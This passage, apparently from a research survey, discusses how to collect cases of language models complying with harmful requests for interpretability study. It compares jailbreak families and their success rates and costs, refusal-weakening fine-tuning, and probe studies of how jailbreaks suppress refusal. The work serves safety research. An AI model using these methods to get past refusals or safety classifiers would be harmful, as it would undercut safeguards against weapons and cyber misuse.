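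UK AISI and FAR.AI were looking for different things. UK AISI's specialists keep working until they get past a system's safeguards, and they invent new attacks when known ones fail. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness for one system, but more than seven hours and a new attack for another released six months later. FAR.AI used only static attacks, which the tester prepares in advance and doesn't adapt to the model's replies. It left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at the scale of its tests, though it acknowledged that they can be especially effective against the most robust models.

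FAR.AI began with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500. The combinations were tested on requests from a set of 360, spread evenly over five domains of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To pass the first round in a domain, a combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests. It then had to succeed on half of another 24, and finally on at least 75 per cent of all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI called the combinations that passed all three rounds universal jailbreaks.

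| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Finding no successes among the 1,000 combinations does not show that none exist. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If the combinations were a simple random sample, the result would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all combinations work. In a space of 100 million, up to about 300,000 could still work.

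The number of universal jailbreaks also doesn't measure how many harmful replies a researcher could collect, so a model with no universal jailbreaks could still be a workable source. A combination that worked on 30 per cent of the requests in every domain would fail FAR.AI's test but would give a researcher about 108 harmful-accepted examples.

Grok 4.5's 385 expert-chosen jailbreaks represent fewer than 385 distinct ways for refusal to fail. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, random and expert-chosen attacks tended to succeed in the same combinations, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues concluded that expertise had made attacks on the same weak points more effective but had not uncovered new ones. One universal jailbreak can produce dozens of harmful replies, but the requests all share the same disguise, and a probe trained on the replies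 might learn to recognise that disguise.

Public contests draw on more people and more methods, but few attempts succeed, and a minority of participants produce all the successes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of a contest that the security company held in November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 per cent of messages. Only 1,179 participants achieved any. They averaged about 133 breaks each, so many of the examples probably reuse methods that had already worked for the same person.

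The two models that held in FAR.AI's test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, may differ from the versions attacked in other reports. *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that a security researcher got past that model's filters in June, within two days of its launch. Poireault reported that Anthropic had brought the model back with a new classifier by 1 July, and FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July. The Next Web has also described how Cisco researchers steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini past their biological safeguards within five turns of conversation. Those product names cover many model versions, so the result doesn't establish that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol gave way, but it does illustrate the gradual kind of attack that a static test can miss.

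### The models that researchers can examine

A researcher needs a model's weights to read its hidden states. Companies publish the weights of open-weight models and keep those of closed models on their own servers. All four models in the table are closed, so an outside researcher who got one to comply could see its reply but not its hidden states.

It is easier to obtain examples from open-weight models. UK AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove their trained refusals, and that anyone running a model on their own hardware can disable the accompanying filters. Developers can't fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest guardrails in a few highly capable closed models. Interpretability research therefore draws most of its examples of harmful compliance from models that are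 easier to break, and its conclusions may not apply to the best-defended systems.

Closed weights don't guarantee strong defences, as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show. Published comparisons between open and closed models also mix the effect of the model with the effect of its filters. For the Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what a motivated attacker would face, but it doesn't show which models would refuse more often if none had filters.

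Working without filters helps research because every request gets a reply from the model itself. The researcher then has no missing data and can match each reply to its hidden states. To test whether a result depends on weak safety training, the researcher could repeat the analysis on several open-weight models that differ in how readily they comply. If the result changes steadily as compliance becomes rarer, extending it to a well-defended closed model would be risky. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives internal access, can check directly whether it holds there.

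### Differences between models and between harms

In Gray Swan's November contest, attempts to break a model succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3 per cent) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4 per cent). At those rates, collecting 100 successful breaks would take about 33,000 attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra and 900 on Nemotron. The choice of model can therefore affect sample size more than any refinement of the attack.

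The company also runs benchmarks with prepared jailbreaks, some in a single message and some over several turns. The table shows the chance that one attempt succeeds against each of three models from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three did slightly worse on biology, although UK AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biological misuse. UK AISI measured how long experts needed to find a jailbreak, using older models and a wider range of subjects. Gray Swan measured how often its own attacks worked, and its biological attacks may be stronger than its chemical ones.

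Defences can also improve in one subject and not in others. Expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many as the older one in each of the other four domains. A researcher who collected examples from Grok 4.5 using only universal jailbreaks would get none on biology. If the refused examples came from all five domains, comparing them with the compliant examples would partly mean comparing different subjects.

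Some apparent examples of harmful compliance are answers to requests that aren't very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 requests from a published jailbreak evaluation in which 31 to 52 per cent of requests, depending on the model, had succeeded without a jailbreak. The "adult content" category included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. For the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be plainly allowed in two.

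Harmful answers are harder to obtain when the questions are unambiguously harmful. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) collects such questions, including requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Attacks were less successful at eliciting harmful replies to these than to the questions in three older collections, StrongREJECT, Do-Not-Answer and SORRY-Bench. Researchers who switch to clearer requests should expect models to comply less often, but each case of compliance will be better evidence that the model helped with something harmful.

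It is hard to write requests that are clearly harmful. FAR.AI meant half of its 360 requests to seek information that is harmful in itself, so that removing a stated motive or rephrasing the question wouldn't make them innocent. Two subject experts rated each of these requests. They largely agreed on biology, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyber, but less often on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures have more legitimate uses. FAR.AI then asked the models under test whether they considered the requests harmful. Every model judged almost every chemistry and explosives request harmful and declined it when there was no jailbreak. This check is useful to anyone studying why models comply with requests they recognize as harmful.

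### How to read a success rate

Before planning a study from a published success rate, a researcher should check what counts as success, which population the requests represent, what the attack conditions were, and how individual attempts were combined into one figure. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who reports such a rate to specify all four.

The measured success rate depends on how strictly success is defined. FAR.AI required a reply to comply, to address the original request and to contain at least half of a list of harmful details. A judge that checked only for the absence of an apology would count many more replies as successes. The wording of a request can also change the rate greatly, as Karne's blunt and indirect versions did. Some comparisons over time are also invalid because the tasks differ. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 per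 cent, in an earlier contest. The rate in November 2026 was 2.8 per cent, but the earlier contest targeted 44 harmful behaviours by AI agents, so the lower figure isn't evidence that models have improved.

Test conditions include the system prompt, the reasoning level, the filters, the attacker's knowledge of the model and the definition of an attempt. In the November contest, each user message counted as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeded on its tenth message contributed one break and ten attempts. Scoring whole conversations would have given a higher success rate for the same events.

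How researchers combine attempts can change a rate more than the attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for an adversarial suffix, scored 0.31. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request alone and varies how the model samples its reply, scored 0.89. But the first score came from one reply per request, and the second from the most promising of 392, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

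$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.01, an attack that fails 99 times out of 100 looks very different as the number of attempts grows.

| Attempts (*k*) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that the attempts are independent. Fresh replies to the same request under the same settings meet both conditions. Messages within one conversation don't, and neither do attempts that an attacker adjusts after each failure. If the settings make the model produce the same reply every time, 392 attempts are no more likely to yield an example than one.

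Researchers also shouldn't put a collection's average success rate into the formula, because success rates differ between requests. Imagine two collections of 100 requests, each with an average success rate of 1 per cent. In the first, every request has a 1 per cent chance of success. In the second, one request always succeeds and the rest never do. After 392 attempts at each request, both collections should produce about 392 harmful replies, but those from the first cover about 98 requests, while those from the second all answer the same one. Only the first set of replies is much use for a study of refusal. Researchers should therefore report how many different requests succeeded as well as how many harmful replies they obtained.

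Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread in two Llama 2 models. As they made the sampling more random, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the most extreme settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts kept rising. Many requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, which made them more likely to succeed at least once over repeated attempts.

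Repeating a request can work almost as well as a jailbreak. When the researchers sent each of the 160 requests from the earlier evaluation to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, unaltered, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original evaluation had scored 88 per cent, although with a different judge. Repetition suits studies of hidden states because it leaves the request unchanged. But the requests include the dating-app question, and the model dates from 2023, so 83 per cent is a poor guide to how often a current model would help with something clearly harmful.

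Errors by the judge add a further distortion, which is worst when compliance is rare. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of genuine successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly credits. The expected success rate is then

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

If 10 of 1,000 replies are genuinely harmful, a judge that catches 90 per cent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag about 59, only 9 of them correctly. The reported rate will be nearly six times the true one. Judges can also miss harmful replies, as the automatic graders in FAR.AI's test did with 23.6 per cent of them. When harmful replies are this rare, a researcher can read every flagged reply, and should do so before counting any as an example.

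## Obtaining examples by changing the request

Researchers can collect harmful-accepted examples without altering the model, either by finding requests it already answers or by changing how they ask. The table compares six methods. Studies of hidden states also need the model's weights, whichever method they use.

| Approach | Access needed | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening plain requests | Text in and out | Judging the replies | Favours requests whose harm is mild or easy to miss |
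| Repeated sampling | Text in and out, with some randomness in the replies | Generating and judging many replies | Favours requests the model is already close to answering |
| Rewording | Text in and out | Checking that each request keeps its aim | Makes harmful requests look milder |
| Published prompt collections | Text in and out | Running many combinations | Repeats a few well-known disguises |
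| Automated search | Weights for some methods, text in and out for others | Computing time | Favours whatever the search's own judge rewards |
| Human conversations | Text in and out | Skilled labour | Spreads the request over several messages |

### Asking plainly, once or many times

Screening means sending plain harmful requests and keeping the ones the model answers. The yield depends heavily on the model. *SafeTune* (2026) tested four small models on the same 137 requests. Qwen 3.5 0.8B gave 102 harmful replies, Gemma 3 1B gave 74, Llama 3.2 1B gave 10 and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B gave 8. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sent 50 requests once each to three somewhat larger models and used a language model to judge how specific and convincing the replies were. Vicuna 7B gave harmful answers to 12 requests, and Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B gave none.

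Screening keeps the original wording of each request, so disguised wording cannot explain why a model complies. But a model may comply because it fails to detect the harm, and a sample collected this way could overstate how often that is the reason for compliance.

Repeated sampling recovers some examples that a single attempt misses. When Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 replies to each unaltered request from Llama 2 7B, the judge marked at least one reply as harmful for 50 per cent of the requests, and an informal manual check put the share at 42 per cent. The best of the eight jailbreaks they tried on this model reached 30 per cent, though with only one reply per request. The 50 per cent is a share of requests, so as few as 25 of the 5,000 replies might be harmful.

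Repeated sampling also limits what a study can measure. A model computes the hidden states of a prompt before it samples the first word of its reply, so all 100 replies to a request start from the same hidden states. If one reply complies and 99 refuse, the hidden states at the end of the prompt can't distinguish them. A study of those states should label each request with the fraction of its replies that comply. A study of the replies can compare compliant and refusing replies to the same request, which removes differences in the request's subject or wording.

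### Changing the wording or the context

Rewording keeps the aim of a request and changes how the user expresses it. When Karne softened the wording of 647 requests, the number that one model answered rose from 12 to 340. Nguyen and colleagues had a helper model rewrite each of their 50 requests using five persuasion techniques, and counted a request as successful if the target model complied with any version. Llama 2 complied with 11 requests, Qwen3 with 18 and Vicuna with all 50. The rewrites are easy to generate, but someone has to check that each still asks for the same thing.

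Translating a request can change the task as well as the wording. The same researchers translated the requests into four languages with little training data. A check for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while the language-model judge counted 4. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies the researchers reviewed, the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

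Researchers can also keep the request word for word and surround it with other text. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play wrappers, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the reply, and tried them on four open-weight models. Average refusal rates, which varied by model and test collection, fell from 41.0–99.4 per cent to 0–10.4 per cent. Because the request is unchanged, researchers can compare hidden states at the same words with and without the wrapper. However, the effect of each part of a wrapper depended on which other parts were present, so the wrapper can't be treated as a single cause. Some replies also neither refused nor gave harmful help.

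Researchers can save work by taking wrappers and disguises from published collections, but developers can read those collections too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that about 50,000 attempts per model with fixed disguises produced 80 confirmed harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5.

### Automated search and human conversations

Automated search tries many changes and keeps the ones that work best. Gradient-based methods use the model's weights to calculate which changes would make compliance more likely. Other methods need only the model's replies, a judge to score them and often a second model to suggest revisions. The table shows how many of 50 requests got a harmful answer with each of three kinds of search in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

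| Search method | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search for a suffix | 9 | 17 | 14 |
| Genetic search, which recombines promising prompts | 0 | 32 | 23 |
| Revision by another language model | 4 | 17 | 10 |

These counts come from unequal numbers of attempts, which can change how the methods rank. On Vicuna, a rewriting search succeeded on 64 per cent of requests and a fixed fictional framing on 32 per cent. When the researchers allowed each method at most five replies per request, the search fell to 16 per cent and the framing rose to 66 per cent. For building a dataset, the number of verified examples per reply, or per hour of computing, is more useful than the success rate.

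A search also keeps the replies its judge scores highest, including any scored too high by mistake. The more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to find such a reply, so a different judge should label the final examples. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same model to guide the language-model revisions and to grade the results.

People can adapt in ways that these searches can't. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. Against one defence they succeeded on 70.4 per cent of 240 requests. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, excluding time spent on failures.

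Less experienced people can produce conversations faster, but not all of the conversations will be relevant. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's students attacked an Italian model for two hours each and produced 1,364 conversations, about 14 per person-hour. Some of their tasks, such as making the model invent facts or reveal a hidden word, did not involve harmful compliance.

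Long conversations are also hard to match with controls. Of the successful attacks on Li and colleagues' 240 requests, 92 per cent took more than one turn. By the final message, the model has processed its own earlier replies, and the full request may be spread over several messages. The published dataset has 537 successful conversations, with the model's replies removed for safety. A researcher who resends the user messages will get different replies, and therefore different hidden states. The dataset also has no failed conversations for comparison.

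### Evidence that jailbreaks differ

If all jailbreaks worked the same way inside the model, a researcher could collect examples with whichever method was easiest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether they do, using 300 harmful requests and 35 jailbreak methods. Their count of 10,800 jailbreak attempts includes the 300 original requests without any jailbreak.

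They ran the prompts on five open-weight models and used an automatic grader to label the replies. Most methods seldom worked.

| Model | Median success rate across methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% |
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% |

On Llama 3.2 3B, then, a median method produced about six harmful replies from 300 requests, and even the best produced only about 42.

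The researchers trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. Failures were so common that a probe could have scored well by always predicting failure, so they balanced the data to make half of the attempts successes. They trained on 80 per cent of the data and tested on the rest, with every method represented in both parts. Accuracy exceeded 80 per cent for the two Llama models and Ministral, and was at least 70 per cent for Qwen and Gemma.

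The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy was typically below 70 per cent, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes transferred better only in Ministral, which the researchers describe as having no safety fine-tuning. They concluded that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, but accepted that a shared feature might exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

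Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They used the probes to alter hidden states while the models processed 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. A small neural network guided the changes, which nearly doubled the compliance rate when made in one direction and reduced it when made in the other. The probes must therefore have learned something that applied beyond individual jailbreak methods.

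### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached a different conclusion by measuring what each jailbreak does to a request. They used 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven models. For each effective jailbreak *τ<sub>j</sub>*, they compared the hidden state at the end of the instruction with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference over a training set *D* of 282 requests:

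$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{P \in D}\big[h(\tau_j(P)) - h(P)\big]$$

In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, these vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66, so the jailbreaks shifted the hidden states in broadly similar directions. Translation into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak, produced a less similar vector.

They next subtracted each vector while the model processed jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded without intervention, including prompts made with other methods. This lowered the average success rate from 100 per cent to between 0 and 14 per cent for every vector in the four models. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 57 to 71 per cent, so general disruption accounts for a substantial part of the drop but not all of it.

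The shared effect seemed to involve harmfulness. In three of the four models, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from a harmfulness direction. Subtracting the vectors worked less well after the researchers removed that component from them. The jailbreak success rate after subtraction rose from 2 to 48 per cent in Vicuna 13B, but only from 5 to 7 per cent in MPT 7B. The size of the drop in harmfulness also did not correspond to how often each jailbreak method succeeded.

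He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, also argue for a general pattern, based on seven jailbreak methods and five Llama and Vicuna models. They trained probes to distinguish plain harmful requests from safe ones, then applied them to jailbreak prompts. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreak prompts as safe. In the last ten, they still classified prompts from some methods as safe, but classified others as harmful even though those prompts could succeed. The results are therefore most consistent across methods in the early layers, but in Llama 2 7B the probes approached 99 per cent accuracy only from about the tenth layer onwards.

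He and colleagues also examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They identified one head associated with refusal and another with affirmative answers, and reported that all seven methods suppressed the first and strengthened the second. Their measurements are less uniform. In Llama 2 7B, a fictional framing reduced the refusal head's activity to 10% of its level on plain harmful requests, but two other methods left it at 100%. One method barely strengthened the affirmative head.

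### Why the findings conflict

Differences in method selection explain only part of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues left out encoded requests and most multi-turn attacks, which may plausibly work through a different mechanism, and used only effective jailbreaks in their main tests. Kirch and colleagues included encodings, but their test on held-out methods also used only the most successful methods. The best method for each of their five models was one that Ball and colleagues had also found effective. Both teams tested Llama 3.2 3B, although Ball and colleagues had only three jailbreaks and 50 successful examples for it.

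A more convincing explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Kirch and colleagues looked for what separates successful attempts from failed ones, while Ball and colleagues measured the average effect of adding a jailbreak, whether or not it succeeded, so their findings could both be true. Suppose one jailbreak encodes the request and fails mostly when the model can't decode it, while another assigns a persona and fails mostly when the request is too blatant. A probe trained on the persona attempts would detect blatancy, which wouldn't help much in predicting whether the model can decode an encoded request. The probe would fail to transfer even if both jailbreaks weakened refusal in the same way.

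The success labels make this more likely because Kirch and colleagues' grader counted vague or incoherent answers as failures. Their failed attempts therefore mixed these answers with refusals, in proportions that probably differed between methods. Random labelling errors are a weaker explanation because they would also have reduced accuracy on the known methods.

The probes' decision threshold could also matter. If a new method shifts the hidden states of all its prompts, a probe trained on other methods may put nearly all of those prompts on the same side of its threshold. Its accuracy would then be close to chance even if it still ranked successful prompts above failed ones. Ball and colleagues' vectors suggest that such shifts are common, so a test of transfer should report both a probe's accuracy and how well it ranks prompts.

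Ball and colleagues' experiment has a corresponding weakness. They found that adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting a jailbreak vector adds some of that direction back. Subtracting the vector may therefore make a model more likely to refuse any request, whichever jailbreak it contains. If so, the experiment shows that one method can counter different jailbreaks, but doesn't show that those jailbreaks share a mechanism.

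Measurements at separate positions support this distinction. In *HARC*, a persona-based jailbreak lowered the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading high, a rewriting attack lowered harmfulness while refusal stayed active, and an attack that hid the request in code lowered both. *HARC* took these readings from a late layer, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Ball and colleagues used middle layers, where *HARC* found the directions much more alike, so the drop in harmfulness they measured may partly have been a drop in refusal.

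Many jailbreaks weaken refusal, but the evidence best fits the view that they differ in how they do so and in what makes an individual attempt succeed. Examples from one method therefore can't substitute for examples from another until a study has shown that results from the first transfer to the second.

### The controls a dataset needs

Successful jailbreaks alone are hard to interpret because the text they add also has an effect. The earlier additive model can include this effect as **w**, alongside those of harm, **a**, and refusal, **b**.

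| Group | Average hidden state |
|---|---|
| Harmful, unaltered, refused | *μ* + **a** + **b** |
| Harmful, altered, accepted | *μ* + **a** + **w** |
| Harmful, altered, refused | *μ* + **a** + **b** + **w** |
| Harmless, unaltered, accepted | *μ* |
| Harmless, altered, accepted | *μ* + **w** |

Comparing refused plain requests with successful jailbreaks gives **w** − **b**, which combines the effect of the added text with the effect of the model no longer refusing. Researchers can use the other groups to separate these effects.

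Comparing the same request with and without the change rules out differences in subject and shows whether the model would have answered anyway. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Vicuna complied with 12 of 50 unaltered requests, so a jailbreak that succeeded on 17 may have added as few as five. Both versions need the same number of attempts, and the rest of the prompt should stay the same. In Chowdhury and colleagues' main comparison, three of the four models (all but Gemma) received a short system message with the unaltered requests but not with the wrapped ones, so the measured effect for those three includes the effect of removing that message.

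**Failed attempts by the same method** show whether a feature is associated with success or only with the jailbreak's presence. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes a signal, computed from the model's scores for possible next words, that leaned towards compliance in 263 of 285 successful jailbreaks. It also leaned that way in 216 of 435 failures, so only 55 per cent of the attempts that showed it had succeeded. If only the successes had been examined, the signal would have looked like a reliable marker of success.

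Chowdhury and colleagues' results show how much this control can change an interpretation. They took the average difference between harmful and harmless requests without a wrapper, **r**, and the same difference with a wrapper, **δ**, and calculated how much of the original difference remained:

$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{r}}$$

If **r** is (4, 0) and **δ** is (1, 2), *ρ* is 4/16, or 0.25. A quarter of the original difference remains, and the change along the second axis doesn't affect *ρ*. In the late layers of three models, successful wrappers left 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the reply. When the model still refused, the figure before the reply was also low, at 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the loss came with the wrapper whether or not it worked, and only the gap between failed and successful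 wrappers is associated with success. A researcher who looked only at successes might attribute the whole loss to the jailbreak's success.

A method that succeeds 4 per cent of the time needs about 2,500 attempts to produce 100 successes, and also produces about 2,400 failures. Researchers should keep these failures, which take no extra work to collect, and separate refusals from unhelpful answers, since the two can have different causes.

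**Harmless requests with the same change.** These control for effects that the added text has on any request. For example, *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) places a request for advice on protecting creative work from piracy within several fictional framings. A detector that flags such prompts is reacting to the framing. Harmless requests also help test interventions. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the internal effect of the role-play scenario, the models complied with fewer harmful requests but did not regain the ability to tell them from harmless ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

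The harmless versions should keep the subject, grammar and requested format of the originals, and someone needs to check them. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and later found one that was still harmful and another that was malformed. Removing both barely changed their results, but two such errors would matter more in a smaller dataset.

Researchers should also use several families of methods, because even with the other three controls, a result may apply only to one kind of disguise. They can test for this by training on some families and testing on another. They should hold out a whole family rather than a single method. Kirch and colleagues' 35 methods, for example, include several variants of the same text encoding, so holding out one variant could leave similar ones in the training data. Each family also needs enough successes to analyse, because if one supplies 90 per cent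 of the examples, the average mostly describes that family.

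## Obtaining examples by changing the model or borrowing responses

A jailbreak adds text to the request and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers can instead send the plain request to a version of the model that refuses less, or take harmful replies from elsewhere and run them through the model they want to study. Both methods let them collect far more examples, but the first replaces the model that refused with an altered one, and the second shows the model processing someone else's reply rather than complying with the request itself.

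The additive model shows what this costs. In the original model, refused harmful requests differ from accepted harmless ones by **a** + **b**, the effects of harm and refusal. In an altered version that answers everything, harmful and harmless requests differ by **a**′, the effect that harm has in that version. Subtracting one difference from the other gives

$$(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})-\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{b} + (\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{a}')$$

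If the alteration didn't change the effect of harm, the last term is zero and the researcher has isolated refusal. Suppose instead that **a** is (2, 0) and **b** is (0, 3), as in study B, and that the alteration halved the effect of harm to (1, 0). The researcher would measure (1, 3) and mistake part of the effect of harm for refusal. The researcher can't detect this error from the altered model's behaviour, because the model answers the harmful requests in both cases.

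Studying an altered model can show how it represents harmful content, but not why an intact model's refusal failed, because the altered model's tendency to refuse is weaker or missing. When an intact model helps with a harmful request, that tendency is present but does not prevail.

### Versions supplied by developers

Some developers have a "helpful-only" version of a model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators can use such a version, with safety classifiers switched off, to estimate the most dangerous help a model could give. Helpful-only models are a convenient source of harmful replies to plain requests, although some still refuse occasionally.

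Outside researchers' access to a helpful-only version is often too limited for interpretability work. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which lets evaluators send requests and read replies, from grey-box access to some internals and white-box access to all of them. Evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes for a short time. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With black-box access to a helpful-only version, researchers can collect its text but not its hidden states. They may also not know how its training differed from that of the released model, in which case they can't tell what changed besides refusal.

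Companies also offer more permissive versions of their models to approved professionals. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), OpenAI gave vetted cyber defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* invites security researchers to apply for more permissive models, though they must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* gives approved users more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses but continues to block help with weapons.

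These versions still refuse the clearest cases of harm, and the developer has authorised many of the answers they do give. An answer that would count as harmful compliance from the public model might therefore be permitted use here rather than a failure to refuse. Comparing the two versions can show where the developer has moved the boundary for refusals.

### Lightly tuned models

Researchers with a model's weights can also use fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusal even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. General instruction data usually weakened refusal, but maths or medical questions usually didn't.

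Weakening a model's refusal can produce many more examples. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with two of 288 harmful requests (0.7 per cent). Versions with weakened refusal complied with 34 to 59 per cent, or roughly 98 to 170 requests, after a light form of fine-tuning.

To find out what had changed inside, Cao and colleagues trained harmfulness probes on each original model and applied them, without retraining, to its fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart a probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were, relative to the spread within each group:

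$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

Dividing a fine-tuned version's *d*′ by the original's gives the share of the separation that remained after fine-tuning. The table shows the median share at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply.

| Fine-tuned versions | Instruction token | Template token |
|---|---|---|
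| Refusal largely kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |

The assumption that **a**′ equals **a** therefore looks reasonable at the instruction token, which is consistent with what Zhao and colleagues found after fine-tuning on harmful data, but it fails at the template token. There, harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, and moved furthest when the model complied. On a scale where 0 is the harmless average and 1 is the harmful average, a request for tools that collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 after one round of tuning, and the model answered it. A request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still refused. The value at the template token reflects the model's tendency to refuse, but no single value determines whether it will.

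The near-perfect result at the instruction token is partly due to the choice of requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and on requests from collections not used to train the probes, model versions with weakened refusal kept only 0.84 of the separation at that token. The change at the template token isn't wholly about harm either, because a control probe for request length also lost separation there, and lost more where refusal had weakened.

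The most important result for sampling is that the fine-tuned models were not mainly answering requests that the original models had nearly answered. Cao and colleagues tested how well the probe's score at the template token ranked refused harmful requests above answered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.70 to 0.96, depending on the model, using scores from the fine-tuned models, but only 0.45 to 0.68 using the original models' scores for the same requests. The fine-tuned models' harmful-accepted examples may therefore cover quite different requests from an intact model's rare failures. Repeating the same training with a different random seed also changed compliance by up to 26 points, so one fine-tuned version is a poor guide to fine-tuning in general.

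A probe trained on one version of the model also needs testing on the other. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that fine-tuning often made existing probes unreliable, although probes for refusal and compliance remained comparatively reliable. This is compatible with the drop at the template token, where the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones but missed a median of 39 per cent of the harmful requests at the original threshold.

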